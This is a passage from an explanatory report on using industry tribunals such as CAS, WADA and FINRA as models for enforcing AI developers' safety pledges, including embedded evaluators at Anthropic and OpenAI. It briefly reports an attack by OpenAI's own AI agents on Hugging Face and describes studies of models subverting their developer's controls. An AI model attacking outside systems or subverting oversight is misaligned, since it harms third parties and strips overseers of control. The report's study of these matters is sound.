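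RUSADA remained non-compliant after the two years ended because it still had to meet WADA's conditions for reinstatement (Flashscore's *WADA says expiration of Russia ban does not put RUSADA in the*). WADA had also found faults in Russian sports law in a September 2022 audit, and it took that dispute to CAS as well (eNCA's *WADA sends Russian anti-doping agency case to arbitration*). Russia eventually passed a law requiring RUSADA to comply with the Code (Athletics Illustrated). In August 2026 the Russian sports minister said he expected a settlement at CAS, an audit and possibly reinstatement that autumn (Балакирев, 2026, *Дегтярев заявил, что ожидает восстановления РУСАДА в правах осенью*). By then RUSADA had been out of compliance for more than three times as long as the two-year penalties lasted, counting from the 2019 vote.

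### The Chinese swimmers

After the Russian award, WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said that WADA "is not the judge but the prosecutor" (Infobae (2021)). A prosecutor also decides which cases go before a judge. In 2021 WADA decided not to take the cases of 23 Chinese swimmers to a judge, and the public did not learn of this for nearly three years.

Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a competition around New Year 2021. Chinese investigators later reported traces of the drug in the kitchen of the hotel where the team had stayed. China's anti-doping agency concluded that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food. It did not suspend them, find a violation or publish the cases. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) could have appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), but its scientists and outside lawyers saw no way to disprove the explanation,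 and WADA let the decision stand. Some of the swimmers won medals in Tokyo that summer. *The New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD revealed the case in April 2024.

WADA had reasonable scientific grounds for not appealing. The concentrations were very low, and some swimmers' results switched between positive and negative within a short time, which fits contamination better than planned doping. But nobody had explained how a prescription heart drug got into a hotel kitchen, and the evidence that it was there came from the Chinese state. Critics also argued that the Code required provisional suspensions and a published finding even if the athletes were blameless. They pointed to the Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva, who tested positive for the same drug in 2021. When a Russian panel cleared her of fault, WADA did appeal, and CAS banned her for four years.

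WADA asked Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to review its handling of the case. He reported in July 2024 that WADA had not favoured China and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable. In his full report that September, however, he found that the Chinese agency had departed from the rules and thought it curious that WADA had kept silent about this. Travis Tygart, the head of USADA, had accused WADA of a cover-up and objected that it had chosen its own reviewer. WADA called the accusations false and politically motivated.

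Cottier's job was to examine WADA's conduct, so his review could not settle whether the contamination story was true. A CAS panel could have heard witnesses on that question in 2021. It might well have cleared the swimmers too, but WADA would then have had a reasoned public decision to cite. The compliance procedure was a weak substitute. Under the 2027 standard, for example, WADA will not normally accuse an agency of non-compliance over a single bad decision in a doping case.

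The dispute also exposed WADA's dependence on governments whose agencies it polices. The United States withheld its 2024 contribution of more than $3.6 million. In November 2026 WADA was still worried about unpaid American and Russian dues, according to Москва 24's *WADA выразило обеспокоенность из-за неуплаты взносов Россией и США* (2026). Russia's minister said banks had refused the country's payments since 2023 because of sanctions. A missed payment, for any reason, can leave WADA short of money while it is deciding how to treat that government's agency.

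### Challenges to CAS

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) created the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in 1984, and at first it paid for the court and had a large say in who sat on it. In 1993 a German horse rider, Elmar Gundel, challenged a CAS award in Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The judges accepted CAS as a genuine arbitration court but warned that its ties to the IOC would be a problem if the IOC were a party to a case. Sports bodies responded in 1994 by putting CAS under a separate council. In 2003 the Swiss court held, in a case brought by two Russian skiers, Larisa Lazutina and Olga Danilova, that CAS was now independent enough to judge the IOC.

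Doubts about CAS's independence persisted because sports organisations choose most of the first members of its council, who then choose the rest. John Coates, the council's president for many years, was also an IOC vice-president for part of that time. The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein took these points to the European Court of Human Rights after CAS upheld her doping ban. In 2018 the court found by five votes to two that CAS had been independent and impartial in her case. It also found that CAS should have given her a public hearing.

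CAS keeps a special list of arbitrators for compliance cases. According to the headnote to the Russian award, CAS has no duty to disclose how it compiles the list, and this secrecy does not make the people on it biased (CAS (2020)). That may be sound law, but the losing side must take a good deal on trust. Under the 2027 standard the parties may nominate arbitrators from CAS's general list instead, though the president must still come from the special one.

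Bias in an individual arbitrator is easier to prove than bias in an institution. In February 2020 CAS banned the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang for eight years over a 2018 drug test that ended with a guard smashing the container of a blood sample. His lawyers then found tweets in which the panel's president, the former Italian foreign minister Franco Frattini, had used insulting language about Chinese people while condemning the dog-meat trade. The Swiss court set the decision aside that December. A new panel reheard the case in 2021 and again found Sun guilty, but cut the ban to four years and three months.

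Two European rulings in 2025 widened outside scrutiny of CAS beyond procedure and bias. In July the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the South African runner Caster Semenya, who had challenged rules on testosterone levels in women's athletics. It found by 15 votes to 2 that the Swiss court had not examined her case rigorously enough, given that she had no choice but to go to CAS. In August the EU's top court ruled in a dispute between the Belgian football club RFC Seraing and the world governing body, FIFA. It held that national courts in the EU must be able to review CAS awards in depth against the EU's basic legal rules, including competition law.

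Both courts objected that athletes and clubs have to accept CAS's jurisdiction to compete, so a court outside sport must be able to review its decisions properly. Neither held that CAS was a sham. The same reasoning could apply to an AI tribunal that developers had to join to do business, but much less to one they could leave.

CAS does sometimes rule against powerful sports bodies. In October 2026, in a case unrelated to doping, it ordered the International Ice Hockey Federation to readmit Russian teams, which the federation had excluded on safety and security grounds. The arbitrators unanimously found too little evidence for those concerns (CAS (2026)). One award doesn't resolve the complaint about who appoints the council, but it is evidence against the idea that CAS simply does what federations want.

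### Exclusion from competition

Sports bodies can stop someone from taking part, which the advertising, press and medicines tribunals cannot do. FINRA can do the same to stockbrokers, but it relies on a statute. Sports bodies get their power largely from contracts and membership rules, because a runner needs rivals to race against and only one organisation can offer an Olympic final.

The power is weaker where a sport doesn't depend on the Olympics. The main North American professional leagues in baseball, basketball, American football and ice hockey have never signed the Code. They have their own audiences and negotiate their own drug rules with the players' unions.

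Exclusion also affects people who had no part in the breach. WADA's standard therefore allows exclusion only where the integrity of an event is at risk, and requires decision-makers to consider first whether untainted athletes could compete as neutrals. In AI, the equivalent group would be customers who had built products on a developer's model.

No AI industry body controls access to anything comparable to an Olympic final, so a developer that lost its case could keep selling its model from its own website. Cloud providers and chip makers would be best placed to exclude it from the market, but some of them develop competing models, and an agreement among them to refuse service would raise questions under competition law.

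## How does FINRA judge brokers under government supervision?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,200 American brokerage firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Its government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and can overturn its rulings. Several brokers have argued in court that this supervision is too loose to satisfy the Constitution, and one has partly won.

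### The law behind the tribunal

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely free to police their own members. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this self-policing to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with one another. It let dealers form associations that registered with the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939, and in 2007 it combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA. A Cato Institute article on AI regulation quotes the early SEC chairman William O. Douglas, who wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped it would never have to use it.

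Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. FINRA must now file changes to its rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. In one routine case, FINRA filed a change to its rules on underwriting and private share sales on 22 January 2026, and the SEC issued its *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change To Amend FINRA Rules* (2026) five days later. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself but rarely does, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

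For more than forty years, brokers could stay out of the NASD and answer directly to the SEC. Congress ended that option in 1983, so a firm generally must belong to FINRA to trade, whereas a publisher can leave IPSO and keep printing.

Member firms fund FINRA through fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading, and they lose their right to trade if they stop paying. FINRA keeps fines separate from its operating budget and restricts their use (FINRA, 2026), so it has less reason to fine firms to raise money.

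### From inspection to charge

FINRA's staff inspect firms and run computer surveillance of trading. They also receive tips, customer complaints and reports from firms, which must tell FINRA when they dismiss a broker and why. If the staff suspect a breach, FINRA's Rule 8210 lets them demand documents and question people under oath. The rule does not bind anyone outside the industry, but brokers who refuse to answer are usually barred from working for any member firm. The Press Complaints Commission had no comparable power.

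Before filing a complaint, the staff normally tell the firm or broker which charges they are considering and invite a response. Most cases then settle. The accused accepts findings and a sanction, usually without admitting or denying the findings, and gives up the right to a hearing. A FINRA office separate from the enforcement staff must approve the settlement or, if there isn't one, authorise the complaint.

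FINRA publishes its settlements and lists brokers' disciplinary records in BrokerCheck, a free public database. So a broker who settles still builds up a record of findings, unlike a newspaper that settles at IPSO.

Firms still have complaints about the process. In 2026 FINRA appeared open to an outside review's recommendations for changing how it enforces its rules. Experts said in Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* that the changes could give firms more transparency and make it easier to earn credit for cooperating.

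### A disputed expense claim

John Saad's case went through every stage, some more than once. Saad worked for an insurance company in Atlanta and was registered as a broker with its affiliate. In July 2006, after a business trip to Memphis was cancelled, he checked into an Atlanta hotel for two days and used forged receipts to claim the cost of flights and a hotel in Memphis. He also claimed for a mobile phone he had bought for someone else. His employer found out and fired him.

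FINRA's enforcement staff filed a complaint in 2007, and a hearing panel permanently barred Saad the following year. FINRA's internal appeal body, the National Adjudicatory Council, upheld the bar, and so did the SEC. But in 2013 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the case back because the SEC had not properly considered points in Saad's favour, including that his employer had dismissed him before FINRA discovered what he had done.

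The Council and the SEC looked at the case again and kept the bar. Saad returned to court, and in 2017 the judges asked the SEC to consider whether a new Supreme Court decision on penalties affected the case. The SEC concluded that it did not, and the court agreed in 2020, 14 years after the supposed trip.

Each body in this chain looks at a case in a different way.

| Stage | Who decides | Time to appeal to this stage | How it treats the case |
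|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing panel | A hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry | Not an appeal | FINRA's staff must prove that a breach is more likely than not |
| National Adjudicatory Council | Members from inside and outside the industry | 25 days | Considers the facts and the sanction afresh, normally on the existing evidence, and can increase the sanction |
| SEC | The commissioners | 30 days | Considers the facts afresh, and can cancel or reduce an excessive or oppressive sanction but not increase it |
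| Federal appeals court | Usually three judges | 60 days | Accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and overturns a sanction only if the SEC abused its discretion |

Saad therefore had three chances to argue about the facts before his case reached a court, and the court never had to decide whether it would have barred him itself. This process gives the accused far more protection than the single review at Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, but it is much slower. An AI developer that used every stage could replace the model in dispute several times before the case ended.

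The hearing resembles a trial, with witnesses, cross-examination and formal rules on motions. FINRA's *OHO Order 26 13 2023080111701* (2026) illustrates the rules on motions. The accused had asked the hearing officer to dismiss the case. FINRA's procedure has no motion to dismiss, so hearing officers treat one as a request to decide the case without a hearing, which needs a statement of undisputed facts and supporting sworn evidence. He had supplied neither, and he had filed on 8 April, after the 27 February deadline.

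### Choosing the sanction

FINRA's adjudicators start from its published Sanction Guidelines, which suggest fines and suspensions for common violations. The guidelines also list factors that should raise or lower the penalty, such as a disciplinary record, an attempt to hide the conduct, or an admission made before anyone found out. Adjudicators can depart from the suggested range if they explain why.

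The guidelines recommend a bar for conversion (wrongfully taking someone else's money or property) of any amount. This is why a false expense claim ended Saad's career, even though no customer lost money. Large firms can face very large fines. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine, FINRA's largest up to that time, and to compensate customers.

FINRA brings several hundred disciplinary actions a year. New actions fell by 14.4% in 2025, according to Ascent RegTech's *FINRA Progress Report* (2026), which treats the decline as a sign of the deregulatory mood in Washington. That is plausible, but better conduct by brokers or a shift to fewer, larger investigations could also explain it.

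Customers who want their money back generally need a different process, FINRA's arbitration forum, where they can claim compensation from a broker or firm. Bressler's *FINRA Seeks Feedback on Modernizing Its Arbitration Forum* lists three rosters from which the arbitrators are drawn, made up of public arbitrators, arbitrators with industry ties and people eligible to chair a panel. The arbitrators can award damages, but they can't suspend or bar anyone. In a disciplinary case, FINRA brings the charge and the customer is at most a witness. Either kind of case can succeed without the other being brought.

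### When the dealers controlled the regulator

Government supervision did not prevent a serious failure at FINRA's predecessor, the NASD. The NASD both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nasdaq’s Pursuit of Exchange Status and an Initial Public Offering* explains. Much of the trading went through market makers, dealers who quote a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and profit from the difference.

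In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that market makers in many of the most heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Shares then traded in eighths, so avoiding the odd ones kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Christie and Schultz suspected the market makers were colluding, and the Justice Department and the SEC both investigated.

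In August 1996, the SEC published a report on the NASD and brought an enforcement action against it. The SEC found that the NASD had not adequately investigated breaches or enforced some of its rules, and that market makers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The NASD had, however, put a great deal of effort into pursuing firms whose customers used Nasdaq's automated system for small orders to profit from out-of-date quotes, a practice that cost the market makers money.

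The dealers had thus benefited from their influence, because the NASD enforced its rules weakly against them but strongly against people who were taking their profits. Counting the NASD's cases would not have revealed the problem, because it was bringing plenty of them.

The NASD had already begun to reorganise. In April 1996 it moved its regulatory work into a new subsidiary, NASD Regulation, and left another subsidiary to run Nasdaq. The SEC temporarily approved this plan in its *Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996). The settlement that August added 14 undertakings. One required the NASD to give the public and others from outside the industry substantial representation in its governance. Another protected an internal audit department that reported to a committee made up mostly of people from outside the industry. The NASD gave up its ownership of Nasdaq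 in 2006.

### The 2026 request for an industry majority

FINRA's board still has more public members than industry members. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 people, with ten industry seats, one seat for the chief executive and the rest for the public. In July 2026 Thomas counted 12 public members.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse the balance on its board, and the SEC published notice of the proposal eight days later. Bureaucracy Times reports that the board would shrink to between 13 and 20 members, with one or two more from the industry than from the public. At the smallest size, seven industry governors would sit with five public ones and the chief executive. Industry members could also hold majorities on the committees for nominations, finance and regulatory policy, but the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA is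 separately asking the SEC to release it from its 1996 undertaking on governance, which still applies.

FINRA argues that the old safeguards addressed a conflict of interest that ended when the NASD separated from Nasdaq. It also says that more industry governors would bring in expertise and represent a wider range of firms. FINRA says its professional staff, its independent adjudicators and the SEC would still protect it from undue influence.

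FINRA no longer has Nasdaq's business to protect, but the SEC's 1996 findings also concerned dealers' influence over the people who investigated them, and brokers still have a reason to want that influence. The board would still not decide ordinary disciplinary cases, but an industry majority could affect how much money enforcement gets and which rules FINRA asks the SEC to approve. Those decisions shape cases years before anyone files a complaint. The proposal was still before the SEC in late November.

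### How much control must the government keep?

FINRA's critics in court rely mainly on the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars private bodies from exercising public power without government control. The Supreme Court applied the principle in 1936 to strike down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a later coal law that let producers' boards propose prices but gave a government commission the final decision.

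Courts seldom used the doctrine after that. *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), a *Harvard Law Review* comment, called it "dead to both academia and the courts" but suggested that a brokerage firm's lawsuit could revive it.

The firm was Alpine Securities. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that it had misused customers' money and securities, traded without authorisation and charged unreasonable fees, according to Public Citizen's *DC Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to FINRA by Broker-Dealer*. The panel ordered Alpine to pay $2.3 million and expelled it. Alpine's appeal within FINRA put the expulsion on hold, but the firm still had to obey an order to stop the conduct. FINRA then accused Alpine of violating that order 35,000 times and sought to expel it through a faster proceeding, in which the expulsion could take effect before the SEC had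 reviewed the case.

Alpine's lawyers argued that FINRA was unconstitutional whatever kind of body it was. As Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains, if FINRA is private, it wields too much government power, and if it is part of the government, nobody appointed its officers the way the Constitution requires. In 2023, a trial judge rejected Alpine's request to stop the proceeding, and Alpine appealed.

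The D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024) gave Alpine a narrow victory in November. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024) explains that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or the time for requesting a review had run out. The judges thought Alpine would likely succeed in showing that expulsion without prior SEC review violated the private nondelegation doctrine. An expelled firm could go out of business before the SEC reviewed its case.

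According to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024), all three judges agreed to block FINRA from expelling Alpine before SEC review, but they split two to one on FINRA's wider authority. The majority let FINRA continue the proceeding and did not decide whether its officers needed a constitutional appointment. The ruling was preliminary, so it protected Alpine while the lawsuit continued but did not settle whether FINRA's structure was lawful.

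Waiting for the SEC can harm customers. If a panel correctly finds that a firm is misusing its clients' money, the firm may be able to continue while the SEC reviews the decision. The SEC could use its own enforcement powers in an emergency, but then the government would be doing the urgent part of the work that Congress gave to FINRA.

### The lawsuits since Alpine

In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case. The Justice Department had argued that a dispute over a preliminary injunction was poorly suited to deciding such large questions, and Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) suggests the justices may simply have agreed. FINRA changed its rules after the 2024 decision, according to the Washington Examiner.

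The rest of Alpine's lawsuit went back to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it in April 2026. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims. The eighth claim was that firms facing FINRA's penalties have a right to a jury. Howell held that Alpine would have to take that claim directly to a federal appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). The jury claim has been stronger since 2024, when the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury to win civil penalties for fraud. Alpine plans to appeal Howell's ruling, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

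Other brokers have brought similar cases. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina's *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026) ended a challenge by a broker who had fought a fine and a lifetime ban for 14 years. His lawyers, in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court Agrees FINRA Is Unconstitutional but Dismisses Case on Timing* (2026), say the judge accepted their constitutional argument but dismissed the case over its timing. Three days later another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, decided *Smith v. SEC and FINRA*, which Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* calls a procedural win for FINRA but a warning on the substance. In April two more firms, Boustead Securities and Sutter Securities, sued in Delaware, alleging that a single filing had set off events that shut them out of the business (InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution*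 (2026)).

FINRA has so far kept nearly all its powers, but it can no longer expel a firm before the government has reviewed the case. That is the power an AI body modelled on FINRA would most want for dealing with a dangerous model already on sale. The Cato Institute argues that such a body would face the same problem as FINRA. It could lose in court if the government had too little control over it, but more control would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

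## Who may bring a complaint?

A tribunal can rule only on breaches that somebody reports or that its own staff find. Industry bodies differ widely in who may start a case, and this partly explains which conduct they never examine.

| Body | Who can start a case | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| National Advertising Division (NAD) | Mostly competitors; also NAD's own staff | Competitors pay a filing fee |
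| Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) | Any member of the public, competitors and the ASA's own staff | Free, but competitors should first try to settle with the advertiser |
| Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) | People whom a story directly affects; in some serious cases, a group that represents them; anyone, if the complaint is about a significant inaccuracy | Free, but IPSO considers the position of the person most closely involved before it hears a stranger |
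| Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) | Anyone, including rival companies and people who stay anonymous | Free for individuals; companies must approach the rival first and pay for each allegation that fails |
| Anti-doping appeals over an athlete | The athlete, the sport's international federation, the athlete's national agency, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) and, for Olympic cases, the International Olympic Committee | Other athletes and foreign agencies have no right of appeal |
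| Anti-doping cases against organisations | WADA | Anyone can send WADA a tip |
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | FINRA's enforcement staff | Anyone can send a tip, but nobody outside can make FINRA bring a charge |

### What each rule does to the caseload

NAD's fee discourages weak complaints, because a competitor will pay only if it expects a ruling to be worth more than the fee. But competitors have little reason to pay when the whole industry makes the same kind of claim. No rival paid to bring any of NAD's 2025 AI cases, for example.

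The public can complain to the ASA for free, which brings in many more complaints and makes organised campaigns easy. The ASA limits the effect of campaigns by judging the advertisement rather than the number of complaints. For example, it ruled against the AI video app PixVideo after only eight complaints.

IPSO's test protects people in the news from strangers who want to reopen a story about them. It also leaves some widely disliked coverage unexamined, such as the 2024 *Sun* headline that the family concerned had not complained about. Exceptions to the test therefore matter. For example, two women's charities brought the complaint that IPSO upheld about the *Sun*'s column on the Duchess of Sussex.

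Allowing anonymous complaints to the PMCPA helps insiders come forward but somewhat lowers the quality of the evidence. The PMCPA cannot ask an informant for more documents if it has no way to reach them. This mattered less in the Novo Nordisk case because the company itself supplied the most damaging evidence.

A closed list of parties works only if someone on the list is willing to act. WADA and swimming's international federation could both have appealed in the Chinese swimmers' cases, and neither did. The athletes who finished behind those swimmers in Tokyo had no right to appeal.

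FINRA can act without a complainant, but to do so it needs inspectors and the power to demand documents. Its staff also decide whom to pursue. Its predecessor, the NASD, used that discretion against firms that were costing the big dealers money.

For AI, a strict affected-party test would be the worst of these rules. A developer that skipped a promised test for biological misuse would slightly increase the risk to everyone, but unless a disaster followed, a panel could not identify anyone who had been harmed. Fees would be almost as bad for campaign groups, which earn nothing from winning. A tribunal open to everyone could limit the number of complaints by requiring each one to quote the pledge and cite some evidence of a breach.

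### What possible complainants know about AI pledges

| Possible complainant | What it can observe | What may deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Published pledges and the behaviour of released models | A counter-complaint, especially if it has the same habits |
| Employee | Test results, internal decisions and launch preparations | Confidentiality terms and the risk of dismissal |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show it | Redactions and the loss of future access |
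| Business customer | How a released model behaves in the customer's own products | Dependence on the supplier |
| Campaign group | Published documents and leaks | Thin evidence and legal costs |
| Government institute | Models that developers submit for testing, sometimes before release | Reliance on developers' consent, and ministers' other interests |

Rival developers have the skill to check a released model against its system card, but they are also the outsiders a developer least wants to see its evidence. NAD lets an advertiser give the challenger only a summary of its trade secrets. The same practice would help here, though a rival might still learn something useful from a summary of a dangerous-capability test.

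Business customers would notice if a safeguard stopped working in their own product. They would learn much less about whether a developer kept its promise to test a model before release, and almost nothing about how it uses models internally.

Campaign groups have to rely mostly on public documents, as the Midas Project did in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Criticising a large company can also bring legal costs. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project for information about the group's funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was behind its critics.

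Government institutes can see more, but they may not be free to accuse anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet ministers did not say whether Google had kept its pledge. An institute that relies on voluntary access also has to consider whether a developer would respond to a public complaint by withholding its next model.

Employees usually know the most about a company's conduct and have the most to lose by complaining. In October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI, published a letter they had sent to its leaders. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead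 of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the researchers warned their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the firings were fair. But the researchers' warning could be right even if OpenAI followed its policies, because an employee who wants to prove that a company broke a pledge will often need to show someone a confidential document.

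A tribunal could reduce that risk by accepting anonymous complaints and demanding the records itself. An employee would then only have to say which promise to look at and which week's records to request. Anonymity might still easily fail in a team of ten people, where colleagues could guess who knew about the problem.

### The assessors inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to see mainly the models. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, starting with GPT-4, the company let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. These teams could learn what a model could do, but they could see little of whether the company then kept its promises.

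In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. Part of their role would be "to verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with an unqualified no.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the access began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes.

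The loss of the veto was a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had relied on a single internal document.

METR's next assessment went much deeper, and Anthropic redacted far more of it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data and took no payment (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

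METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

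That is a sensible compromise for a public report, since readers at least know what is missing, but it would be a poor basis for a ruling. A panel that saw only the published version would have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and Anthropic could not fairly contest a finding without discussing the evidence it wanted to keep secret.

In a second report published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR came close to the kind of finding a tribunal would make. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

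"Plausible" is a lower standard than the "more likely than not" that most tribunals require. Crossing the threshold might also not have been a breach, depending on what Anthropic had promised to do at that point. METR could only publish its opinion, while a tribunal could have asked for the private evidence, heard Anthropic's answer and settled both questions.

Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff have, as METR acknowledges, strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The first objection is hard to answer. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The social ties are also a reasonable worry, although METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic and told readers how much the company had removed.

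Other evaluators have a financial conflict of interest, since one that hopes to renew a large contract has an obvious reason not to file a complaint against its client. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also concedes that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

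### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject and terms, and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication or redact confidential information.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the company's controls over them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the project's publication terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless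 OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Apollo would find it hard to act on an employee's tip. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A nervous employee would probably not contact them under that rule. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

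METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, so it is the least likely of the four to bring a complaint.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail on terms. Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected safety tests and records of earlier runs. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and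 what OpenAI declined.

Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. That is a serious gap for judging pledges, because the public has no other way to learn how developers treat those models.

These terms have already produced a dispute over a pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

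A campaign group could bring this complaint without inside information, because the promise and the terms are both public. OpenAI's best defence would be that a first phase does not have to deliver everything Altman promised. A panel would then have to decide how long he had to deliver it.

Many other pledges would be harder to base a complaint on. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or disprove. Even an assessor with full access to a company's files would struggle to prove that the company had broken a promise to keep risk "low".

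### Where an assessor can take a complaint

METR, Apollo and Transluce have no AI industry tribunal to which they can bring a complaint. They can publish what their terms allow, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. The committee is not an outside judge, because it is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees OpenAI, although Transluce describes it as independent.

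If the industry did create a tribunal, the assessors' contracts would have to change for them to be useful complainants. The contracts would need to let them give the panel unredacted evidence in confidence, including evidence about internal models, and protect them from losing access for doing so. Without that protection, a developer could discourage complaints by not inviting an assessor back, which would not breach the contract.

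## Do tribunal rulings change what companies do?

Companies usually obey a ruling against them, according to the tribunals' own figures. There is much less evidence that rulings stop those companies from breaking the rules again, or deter their competitors from breaking them. Independent studies of drug companies and financial advisers found many repeat offenders.

### What the tribunals count

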